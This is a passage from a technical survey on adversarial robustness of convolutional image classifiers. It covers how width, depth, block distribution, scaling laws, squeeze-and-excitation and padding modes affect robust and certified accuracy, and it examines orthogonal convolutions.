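| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, the wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy. When λ was tuned for each width, the widest network was the most robust. All three tuned networks had a stability of about 72%, so width helped by allowing higher clean accuracy at the same stability.

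Mądry and colleagues' loss was even more sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 50.12% to 55.78%. Since 2 was the largest value they tried, the best setting may be higher. An experiment that trains every width with the same λ therefore underestimates the robustness of wide networks.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. For a fully connected network with H layers of m neurons, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input grows at most in proportion to √(mH). Quadrupling either the width or the depth doubles this limit. The proof fixes the first and last layers and keeps the other weights close to their random starting values, which real adversarial training does not do. Wide networks also may not reach the limit. But when Wu and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant of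 wide residual networks during adversarial training, wider networks generally had larger values.

Tuning λ by hand on a wide network takes a lot of computation. One method instead adjusts λ during training to keep the ratio between the two parts of the loss near the value that worked best on a thin network. On WRN-34-10, it arrived at λ = 16.43 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%, about the same as manual tuning. With extra unlabelled images, it reached 60.02% under AutoAttack on WRN-28-10 and 61.84% on a network twice as wide.

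### Initialization and average sensitivity

According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, the effect of width can change direction as a network grows, and the effect of depth depends on the initial weights. They measure how much a small random change to the input alters the output on average, relative to the size of the change. For a fully connected network with L layers of m neurons, d inputs and o outputs, they prove that this sensitivity is at most a constant times

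√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

This applies to He initialization, the usual choice of σ = √(2/m). The first term grows with width until m = L³/2 and then shrinks. If we take the formula literally, the peak for ten layers is at 500 neurons. In a very wide network the first term vanishes, so the limit depends on neither width nor depth. In narrower networks, where the first term remains, more depth raises the limit. The limits from the two earlier theories, by contrast, keep growing with √m at any width.

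LeCun initialization uses σ = √(1/m) and multiplies the whole limit by (1/√2)^(L−2). With ten layers this factor is 1/16, so depth appears to help a great deal. Zhu and colleagues confirmed these patterns on MNIST, using fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers of 16 to 16,384 neurons. Sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased. As depth increased, it rose under He initialization and fell under LeCun initialization.

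Part of the benefit of LeCun initialization comes only from scale, because its smaller weights shrink the class scores as much as they shrink the scores' sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues also warn that deep networks are hard to train from such small weights.

Their results are weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose a random direction. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs, the worst change has about 55 times the effect of a typical random change of the same length. They also trained their networks on unmodified images, so separate experiments are needed to show how size affects adversarially trained networks.

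### Distributing the blocks

Hanxun Huang and colleagues adversarially trained 125 variants of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The standard network has three stages of five residual blocks, with 160, 320 and 640 channels, so its depth can be written as 5-5-5. The variants had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, in every combination. The researchers trained them all the same way, using PGD-10 at 8/255, and measured their robust accuracy with PGD-20.

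Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and robust accuracy varied by about six points among networks with about 20 million. The best network had 9-7-1 blocks and a robust accuracy of about 54%, while the standard 5-5-5 network ranked 45th with about 52%.

The best network, 9-7-1, has 22 million parameters, about half as many as the standard one, although it has 17 blocks instead of 15. A block in the last stage has about 7.4 million weights, compared with 1.8 million in the second stage and 0.5 million in the first. But all blocks need about the same computation, because each stage has a quarter as many positions as the one before. With two more blocks, the 9-7-1 network therefore needs about an eighth more computation than the standard one.

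Huang and colleagues ranked the networks on the test images, so the top network may have come first by chance. The general pattern is more reliable. All of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and four had at least seven in the second. When they changed one stage at a time and left the others at five blocks, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

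Width had a similar effect. Reducing the widening factor from 10 to 4 in only the last stage gave a robust accuracy of 54.99% with 17 million parameters and reduced computation by more than a quarter. Combining the best depths with the best widths brought no further gain.

The last stage is still necessary, since removing it lowered robust accuracy by two points compared with the standard network. Keeping one block and cutting its widening factor to 2 gave about the same robust accuracy as the standard network, with 70% fewer parameters.

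They then scaled the 10-10-4 design up and down by multiplying all its widths by the same number.

| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5-5-2 | 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.1 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.3 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.1 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

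The 5-5-2 network was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, although it had less than a tenth as many parameters. Increasing the parameter count sixteenfold from the 5-5-2 network improved robustness by only 1.3 points.

WRN-34-R, the largest network in the table, has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12, a uniform network with a widening factor of 12. Its accuracy was 2.3 points higher under PGD-20 but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack (50.03% compared with 49.18%). With TRADES, its lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. Shihua Huang's group later trained both networks with TRADES and found a lead of 1.3 points, so the improvement seems to be real. But WRN-34-R needs twice as many FLOPs as WRN-34-12, because more of its weights are in stages with large feature maps.

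Hanxun Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output and so most directly affects the network's Lipschitz constant. When they shrank that stage, the measured constant fell and stability rose. Less overfitting doesn't seem to be the reason, since WRN-34-R lost 4.3 points of robust accuracy from its peak during training to the end, while WRN-34-12 lost 3.2.

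Hanxun Huang and colleagues' results may also depend on λ. They compared the 125 networks using λ = 1, the setting at which Wu and colleagues found wide networks especially unstable. They describe their redesign as an alternative to the stronger regularisation that Wu and colleagues recommend. If the redesign does substitute for stronger regularisation, some of the gain from a smaller last stage might disappear in a network with a well-tuned λ.

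### Deep and narrow networks at equal FLOPs

Shihua Huang and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale in 2022, using TRADES. They trained 343 networks with between 2 and 11 blocks in each stage, and another 512 with widening factors between 4 and 20. Neither the total number of blocks nor the total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. Networks with the same FLOPs differed considerably in robust accuracy, depending on how their blocks and channels were distributed across stages.

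The best networks again had a small last stage. Averaging over them gave a ratio of 2:2:1 for the blocks in the three stages and 2:2.5:1 for the widening factors. These ratios leave open how to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width, so they varied this division at several FLOP levels. They added up the blocks and the widening factors over all three stages and calculated

depth share = blocks / (blocks + widening factors).

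Robust accuracy rose until the depth share reached about 0.7 and fell quickly beyond that, which led to the paper's 7:3 rule for depth to width. The smallest network that follows the rule, WRN-A1, has 14-14-7 blocks and widening factors of 5-7-3. The blocks sum to 35 and the widening factors to 15, so its depth share is 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. WRN-28-10, which needs about the same number of FLOPs, has a depth share of 0.29.

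The value 0.7 depends on the units used to measure depth and width. If we counted the two convolutions in each block separately, WRN-A1 would have a depth share of 70/(70 + 15), or 0.82. A widening factor of 1 means 16, 32 and 64 channels in the first, second and third stages, and a different base width would also change the ratio. The rule can guide the design of similar wide residual networks, but a designer can't apply it directly to networks with other blocks or stages.

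WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the parameters and about an eighth of the FLOPs. Both use the basic block, so this comparison shows the effect of redistributing depth and width. The group's full design, RobustResNet-A1, also replaces the basic block with their improved bottleneck block. The table shows their TRADES results on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean | AutoAttack |
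|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% |

Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.1 points, with more than seven times the parameters and FLOPs. RobustResNet-A1 did better than both, but part of its lead comes from its new block. Shihua Huang and colleagues estimate that the block alone adds about 3 points, the new distribution of depth and width alone about 2.5, and both together a little more than 3.5, so the gains overlap.

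All of these networks were trained with λ = 6. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, raising λ from 6 to 18 improved WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.25 points, about as much as Shihua Huang and colleagues gained from the new distribution. Their preference for narrow networks could therefore come partly from using a value of λ that suits such networks. A comparison with λ tuned separately for each shape would settle this.

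### Networks with more stages

Networks for ImageNet usually have four stages, so a rule for three stages doesn't cover them. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, therefore looked for a rule that works with any number of stages. They divide the number of channels by the number of blocks in each stage except the last, then average these ratios. They leave out the last stage because earlier work had shown that it should be small.

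The standard ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels in their 3 by 3 convolutions. Dividing channels by blocks in each of these stages and averaging the results gives a width-depth ratio of 32. Peng and colleagues sampled networks with three to six stages and a size similar to ResNet-50, and trained them on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

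The next table applies both groups' measures to networks with basic blocks. WRN-82-8 comes from a later study of scaling.

| Network | Blocks | Widening factors | Depth share | Width-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 10-10-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 0.33 | 48 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 16-16-16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-82-8 | 13-13-13 | 8-8-8 | 0.62 | 15 |
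| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 0.70 | 11 |

WRN-A1 falls within the range that Peng and colleagues found, even though the two groups used different datasets, sizes and training methods. This agreement is good evidence that standard wide residual networks are too wide for their depth. The range, like Shihua Huang's rule, depends on what counts as a block.

Peng and colleagues then changed ResNet-50 step by step while keeping it at about 26 million parameters. They first changed its depth and width, giving its four stages 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels. This alone raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy from 56.05% to 57.85%. They then made the first layers reduce the image's resolution more gradually, added squeeze-and-excitation modules, and replaced ReLU with SiLU. These three changes brought robust accuracy to 39.65%.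 Depth and width account for about a third of the total gain, and SiLU for about another third.

### The dispute over squeeze-and-excitation

Peng and colleagues' use of squeeze-and-excitation (SE) contradicts the advice of Shihua Huang and colleagues, who found that the standard module lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless they added a skip connection around it. An SE module compresses the averages of C channels to C/r numbers, then computes a scaling factor for each channel. Peng and colleagues suspected that the reduction ratio r explained the disagreement, since Huang and colleagues had tested the standard module only at r = 16. They tried six values of r on WRN-22-10, also on CIFAR-10.

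| Reduction ratio r | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No SE module | 83.82% | 48.38% |
| 2 | 86.95% | 49.14% |
| 4 | 86.75% | 49.13% |
| 8 | 86.48% | 49.11% |
| 16 | 84.97% | 48.89% |
| 32 | 83.61% | 48.20% |
| 64 | 82.90% | 47.44% |

Less compression gave better results, but r can't fully explain them. At r = 16, Peng and colleagues measured a gain of 0.4 points under PGD-20, while Shihua Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues tested a bottleneck network about ten times as large and trained it differently, and any of these differences could reverse such a small effect.

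The SE module's benefit on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from higher clean accuracy. With r = 2, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under AutoAttack fell from 57.7% to 56.5%. The module helped more on ImageNet, where adding it to the standard ResNet-50 with r = 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 2.1 points. These gains are a good reason to use SE on ImageNet, but the choice matters little on CIFAR-10.

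### Scaling laws for robustness

The largest gains on CIFAR-10 since 2022 have come from more training pictures. Generative models can produce them in almost unlimited numbers, so the size of the network and the number of pictures compete for the same computing budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how to divide it. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the formula

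loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

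With high-quality generated images, the best number of parameters grows as the compute budget to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the best choice is about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. With the lowest-quality images, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the budget should go to the network when extra images are less useful for training.

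By this standard, the best earlier network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has only 79 million parameters, on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

WRN-82-8 is also deeper and narrower than WRN-70-16, so its shape may have contributed to the gain. The scaling law can't separate the two effects because it includes parameter count but not depth or width. No two of the eight networks used to fit it have the same size but different shapes.

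With a larger compute budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-94-16, which has about 366 million parameters judging from its layer sizes, on 500 million images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy was a record in 2024, almost three percentage points above the previous best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

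The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the record network. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, but a small human test gave a similar limit. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 had misclassified. If people could label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

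Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Three people from one laboratory are too few for a precise estimate, but the test suggests that no architecture could reach 100% at 8/255.

### What architecture adds when data grow

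Peng and colleagues tested their complete redesign with different amounts of generated data. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for each standard network and a redesigned network of the same size. The rows without generated data use Mądry and colleagues' loss.

| Standard network | Generated pictures | Standard | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
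| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

For the large network, the gain from architecture shrank to 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. Going from 1 million to 50 million generated images raised the standard WRN-70-16 by 5.7 points, far more than the redesign did. WRN-82-8, which uses ordinary blocks but divides the budget better, later beat the redesigned network by half a point with less than a third of its parameters.

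The smaller network, WRN-28-10, kept its gain from the redesign when one million generated images were added, slightly outperforming the standard WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters. A small network may benefit more from a good architecture because its capacity limits it sooner. The gain also depends on the loss function, as redesigning WRN-28-10 added only 0.31 points with TRADES and no generated images.

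RobustResNet-A1's lead over WRN-28-10 also shrank as training improved. Shihua Huang and colleagues measured a 2.8-point lead under AutoAttack with the basic training method. With longer training and weight averaging, the lead over the best earlier WRN-28-10 result was 1.9 points, and with 500,000 additional photographs it was 0.9. Other groups had trained the WRN-28-10 networks in the last two comparisons, so small differences in training may have affected those two leads.

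On ImageNet, architecture made a much larger difference. Peng and colleagues' redesign raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 34.96% to 44.14%, and that of WRN-101-2, a wide 101-layer network, from 42.00% to 48.94%. The redesigned ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, was more robust than the standard WRN-101-2, with 127 million. They trained these networks without generated images, so the gains might shrink with more data, as they did for the large network on CIFAR-10.

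## Padding at the image border

Padding adds no weights to a network, but it changes what every convolution computes near the border. The padding mode determines the values the kernel is applied to beyond the image edge. The table shows the row 1 2 3 4 with two values added at each end.

| Mode | Padded row | Source of the added values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 0 **1 2 3 4** 0 0 | constants |
| Reflect | 3 2 **1 2 3 4** 3 2 | the row mirrored at its end |
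| Replicate | 1 1 **1 2 3 4** 4 4 | copies of the last value |
| Circular | 3 4 **1 2 3 4** 1 2 | the opposite end of the row |

A designer can also leave padding out, which makes every map smaller than its input.

The padding size is the number of rows and columns added on each side. The designer can choose it independently of the mode, but it usually follows from the kernel size k. At a stride of one, a layer with an odd k keeps its map size if the padding size is k/2 rounded down, which is 1 for a 3 by 3 kernel and 4 for a 9 by 9 kernel. Engineers call this "same" padding. An experiment that enlarges the kernels but keeps the map sizes therefore enlarges the padding too.

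### Border effects on interval bounds

Zero padding narrows interval bounds near the image border. Suppose a 3 by 3 kernel has nine equal positive weights w and every input pixel has radius e. IBP adds up the weighted radii beneath the kernel, and padding zeros contribute nothing because an attacker can't change them. The output radius is therefore 9we in the interior, 6we at an edge and 4we at a corner. With circular padding it is 9we everywhere, because the padding consists of image pixels, which the attacker can change.

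The difference grows over several layers. After three such layers with zero padding, the radius is 23% of the interior radius at a corner and 48% at an edge far from any corner. The effect is also larger in small maps. Zero padding reduces a single layer's radius, averaged over all positions, by 4% in a 32 by 32 map, 8% in a 16 by 16 map and 16% in an 8 by 8 map.

Zero padding shrinks the signal at the border as well as the radii, so the smaller radii don't by themselves make a network easier to certify. If the whole image has brightness c, the outputs are 9wc in the interior, 6wc at the edges and 4wc at the corners, so the radius is the same fraction of the output everywhere.

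Reflect and replicate padding can make a verifier less precise. For example, with reflect padding, a kernel row with weights 1, 0 and −1 at the left end of the row 1 2 3 4 covers the second pixel, the first pixel and the second pixel again. The output is the second pixel minus itself, which is always zero, but a verifier that pads first and then treats all the values as independent gives it a radius of 2e.

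For random, normally distributed weights, treating the copies as independent makes the radius about 24% too large at an edge, 54% too large at a corner, and 2.5% too large on average over a 32 by 32 map. The verifier can avoid this error by adding the weights that fall on the same pixel before it takes absolute values. Circular padding doesn't cause this error in a single layer, because a kernel never covers the same pixel twice unless the map is narrower than the kernel.

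Leaving out padding reduces the number of ReLUs. Three 3 by 3 convolutions without padding turn a 32 by 32 image into maps of 30, 28 and 26 pixels a side. These have 2,360 ReLUs per channel, 23% fewer than the 3,072 with "same" padding. A complete verifier may have fewer unstable ReLUs to split, but the network also has fewer activations to represent the image.

No published experiment appears to compare certified accuracy or verification time across padding modes in networks certified with interval or linear bounds. Verifiers can handle different padding choices. *CNN-Cert* (2018), for example, gives linear bounds for general strides and padding. But researchers have usually treated padding as a detail. *CAPM* (2024), a study of verification for networks with max-pooling, adjusted stride and padding only to keep the number of parameters close to that of earlier networks. Padding can change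 this number when a dense layer follows the convolutions, because it affects the size of the maps. If 32 maps feed 100 neurons, the dense layer has 819,200 weights for maps of 16 by 16 and 460,800 for maps of 12 by 12.

### Padding modes under attack

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, directly measured how padding affects robust accuracy. They trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with all four padding modes and four kernel sizes, using adversarial examples made by single-step FGSM at a radius of 8/255. They then attacked 1,000 test images. Judging from the results for the individual attacks, the test radius was also 8/255. Each entry in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both averaged over ten training runs.

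| Kernel | Zero | Reflect | Replicate | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 71.84% / 36.88% | 73.11% / 36.82% | 70.79% / 35.91% | 69.17% / 32.09% |
| 5×5 | 73.72% / 37.48% | 73.08% / 37.12% | 74.02% / 37.30% | 71.34% / 32.34% |
| 7×7 | 73.86% / 37.42% | 73.10% / 37.26% | 73.89% / 37.08% | 67.33% / 30.16% |
| 9×9 | 73.51% / 37.49% | 73.90% / 37.25% | 72.24% / 36.89% | 71.53% / 31.09% |

Circular padding was the worst, with robust accuracy 4.8 to 7.3 percentage points below that of zero padding. Its clean accuracy was also lower, but that explains only part of the gap. At kernel size 3, AutoAttack accuracy was 51% of clean accuracy with zero padding and 46% with circular padding.

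The other three modes performed similarly. At kernel size 3, zero padding led reflect padding by 0.06 points under AutoAttack, which is less than one image per network. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest trying reflect or replicate padding in adversarial training because these modes can raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Reflect padding raised clean accuracy by 1.27 points at kernel size 3 but lowered it at sizes 5 and 7, and its average advantage over all four sizes is less than 0.1 points. Replicate padding was slightly worse than zero padding on average.

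With ordinary training, zero padding had a clearer lead. At a small radius, apparently 1/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack with 3 by 3 kernels was 8.5%, compared with 5.8% for reflect, 4.9% for replicate and 4.7% for circular padding. With 9 by 9 kernels, zero padding reached 39.2% and circular padding 30.5%. At 8/255, most of these networks had almost no robust accuracy with any type of padding.

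The large gain from 9 by 9 kernels could have come from the larger kernels or the larger padding, since both increased together. Gavrikov and Keuper think the kernels are the more likely cause. A 9 by 9 kernel also has nine times as many weights as a 3 by 3 kernel, and in the last stage, where the maps are 8 by 8, it extends past the border at every position. Almost none of the gain remained under adversarial training.

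They also mapped where successful attacks changed the image. In ordinarily trained networks, the per-pixel version of AutoAttack's first attack made larger changes at the outermost pixels, where kernels overlap the padding, while Square Attack made smaller ones there. Adversarial training removed most of these irregularities. CIFAR-10 objects are usually centred, so padding might matter more on images with important details near the border.

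### The order of attacks in AutoAttack

Gavrikov and Keuper argue that AutoAttack favours zero padding because of the order in which it runs its attacks. It starts with APGD-CE, the version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss, and runs each later attack only on images that survived the earlier ones. Zero padding did best against APGD-CE with a per-pixel limit. But when they ran the attacks separately and averaged the results over all attacks and both per-pixel and Euclidean limits, zero padding never came first. Reflect padding did best at kernel sizes 3 and 9, and replicate padding at 5 and 7. They say APGD-CE leaves too few images for the later attacks to show these differences.

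However, the order of the attacks affects only how many broken images are attributed to each one. Apart from random variation, the same number of images survive all the attacks in any order. Suppose APGD-CE breaks 60 of 100 images on network A, and Square Attack breaks 56 of the same 60. On network B, APGD-CE breaks 62, and Square Attack breaks 52 of the same 62. The combined robust accuracy is 40% for A and 38% for B. Averaging the separate results gives 42% for A and 43% for B, which reverses the ranking.

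Zero padding is at least as good as reflect and replicate padding when accuracy is measured against the combined attacks. This figure is closer to true robust accuracy than the average over separate attacks, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. The average is still useful for seeing how a padding mode affects each attack.

### Networks without padding

Gavrikov and Keuper also removed the padding from all convolutions in ResNet-20. In a residual block, the convolutions' output F(x) is then smaller than the input x, so they surrounded F(x) with zeros before adding the two. Near the border, the block therefore passes on only its input. The deepest feature maps shrank from 8 by 8 to 4 by 4.

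To restore the size of the deepest feature maps, they enlarged the images to 48 by 48 pixels, either by ordinary upscaling or by outpainting, in which a generative model generates new surroundings for the picture. The table shows results for the adversarially trained networks with 3 by 3 kernels, under separate attacks at 8/255.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 71.84% | 40.22% | 37.62% | 44.59% |
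| No padding | 67.40% | 38.60% | 35.93% | 41.50% |
| No padding, upscaled images | 47.80% | 31.50% | 28.00% | 31.03% |
| No padding, outpainted images | 40.62% | 29.00% | 24.80% | 26.27% |

Removing padding lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points and robust accuracy by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Accuracy under the FAB attack was 52% of clean accuracy with zero padding and 53% without padding, so the unpadded network was no more fragile on the images it classified correctly. Its smaller feature maps may explain the lower accuracy.

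Enlarging the images made the results much worse. It gave the attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change, but Gavrikov and Keuper consider the drop too large for this to be the only cause. The outpainting model also altered parts of the original images.

For ordinary training, the published table rows for upscaled and outpainted images are identical in all seven values, including a clean accuracy of 89.69%. Two such different treatments are very unlikely to give the same results to two decimal places, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The two methods can't be compared for ordinary training until someone corrects the table.

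### Circular padding and shifted images

The weakness of circular padding may come from making a network less sensitive to position. Suppose we shift an image to the right, and the pixels that leave on the right return on the left. A convolution with circular padding and a stride of one produces the same feature map as before, shifted by the same amount. If the network then averages each map to one number, its scores don't change.

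*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which shift invariance makes a classifier less robust. The two classes are a grey image with one white dot and a grey image with one black dot. On a scale where grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images are a Euclidean distance of 2 apart, and a linear classifier can have a margin of 2. A linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot appears can use only the average brightness, so its margin is 2/√d for an image with d pixels, or 0.07 for 28 by 28 pixels.

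They also tested the idea on MNIST, using networks with a single convolutional layer and 28 by 28 kernels. Without padding, such a kernel fits the image in only one position, so the layer is an ordinary dense layer. As they increased the circular padding from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%. The networks that were less sensitive to shifts were also less robust under PGD.

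This doesn't hold for all data. When Singla and colleagues built classes from random patterns, an attacker had to change an image by 0.113 on average to fool a dense network but only 0.033 to fool a convolutional one. For classes made of regular waves, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the dense network. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of two basic waves, whereas shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns that the network has to put in the same class.

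The explanation fits ResNet-20 only partly. The network uses a stride of two at two points, so with circular padding its scores stay the same only for shifts by multiples of four pixels. Singla and colleagues also trained on unmodified images, and Gavrikov and Keuper didn't measure sensitivity to shifts, so the cause of circular padding's poor result under adversarial training remains open. Another possible cause is that circular padding places unrelated parts of a scene, such as sky and ground, side by side.

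### What each mode costs

Circular padding is also the slowest mode. Gavrikov and Keuper timed each mode on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, with one 32 by 32 input and 32 filters of 3 by 3.

| Operation | Zero | Reflect | Replicate | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding alone | 21.87 µs | 12.55 µs | 10.10 µs | 56.96 µs |
| Convolution with padding | 55.65 µs | 76.86 µs | 74.04 µs | 132.60 µs |

A convolution with circular padding took 2.4 times as long as one with zero padding. Zero padding on its own was slower than reflect or replicate padding, but the complete convolution was faster with zero padding, presumably because the software has an optimised routine for that case. The times were measured on a single small image, so fixed overheads probably make up much of them, and the ratios may differ for large batches.

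### Padding in orthogonal convolutions

Despite these disadvantages, many designs for orthogonal convolutions assume circular padding because it makes the mathematics much simpler. A convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 map corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. With circular padding, the Fourier transform, which describes a map as a sum of waves, splits this matrix into 1,024 separate 64 by 64 matrices, one for each wave frequency. Zero padding breaks the pattern that makes this split possible. The layer with circular padding is orthogonal exactly when all the small matrices are, and Lai and colleagues use the split to prove that their block reflector convolution is orthogonal.

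In *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021) worked out when an orthogonal convolution exists, including for layers whose input and output differ in size. With circular padding, one exists for almost every layer shape in common use. An exception is the 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of two that many residual networks place on the skip path when they double the number of channels.

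With zero "same" padding and a stride of one, only trivial orthogonal convolutions exist. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), which introduced the BCOP layer, gives a short proof for one dimension. Take a single channel and a kernel with weights a, b and c. In an orthogonal matrix, the squares of the entries in each row add up to 1. At the left end the kernel's first weight falls on padding, and at the right end its last weight does, so

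b² + c² = 1 at the left end, a² + b² + c² = 1 in the middle, and a² + b² = 1 at the right end.

The first two equations give a = 0 and the last two give c = 0, so only the central weight remains. In an image, such a layer can mix the channels at each position but can't combine neighbouring pixels, which is the purpose of a convolution.

Achour and colleagues prove that no orthogonal convolution without padding exists if the layer has a stride of one and at least as many output channels as input channels, assuming a kernel larger than one pixel and a map about twice as wide as the kernel. An orthogonal layer must preserve the length of every change to its input. In one dimension, only one kernel weight per output channel touches the first pixel, and only the weight at the kernel's other end touches the last pixel. The squares of each of these two sets of weights would have to add up to 1,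 for a total of 2. But the squares of all the weights together must also add up to 1, because all of them touch a pixel in the middle.

These results rule out exact orthogonality, but they don't rule out useful certificates. Achour and colleagues note that layers with zero padding or no padding can be approximately orthogonal, and a Lipschitz certificate only requires that a layer never lengthens a change by more than its stated constant. *LOT* (2022) uses this freedom by surrounding the input with zeros, applying an orthogonal circular convolution to the enlarged map, and cropping the result to the original size. The wrap-around then brings in only zeros. Adding zeros and applying the orthogonal convolution both preserve the length of a change, and cropping cannot lengthen it, so the constant is still at most 1.

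A drawback of zero padding is that part of a change in the input may disappear. A kernel that shifts the image one pixel to the right is orthogonal with circular padding, but with zero padding it discards the last column. Still, *LOT* reports that zero padding made the model more robust than circular padding did. This is a rare direct comparison of padding modes in a certified network, and it agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's results under attack.

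A bound on a layer's Lipschitz constant computed for circular padding may be too low when the layer uses zero padding. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, prove that multiplying the circular bound by a correction factor makes it safe. For 3 by 3 kernels on a 32 by 32 map, the factor is about 1.04 when their formula uses three iterations. Over 20 layers, it would multiply to about 2 and halve the certified radius, so they also derive a bound directly for zero padding. In a network of 20 convolutional and 7 dense layers, rescaling the weights with this bound instead of an older, looser one raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.8% to 63.5% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

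A method's code sometimes uses different padding from its proofs. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) points out that SOC's proofs assume circular padding but its code uses zero padding. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) write that the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

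A short calculation suggests that the mismatch is harmless in SOC's original form. Zero padding removes only the entries of SOC's matrix A that reach beyond the border, and it removes them in matching pairs, so the transpose of A is still −A and the exponential of A is still orthogonal. This doesn't contradict Achour and colleagues, because the exponential now acts differently near the border and so is no longer a convolution with one fixed kernel.

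Reflect and replicate padding are riskier in these networks because copying a pixel can increase the length of a change to the image. With replicate padding, a kernel that shifts the image one pixel to the right turns the row 1 2 3 4 into 1 1 2 3. A change to the first pixel now appears twice, so its length grows by a factor of √2. After a diagonal shift, a change to a corner pixel can appear four times, which doubles its length. A certificate computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for this layer would be invalid.

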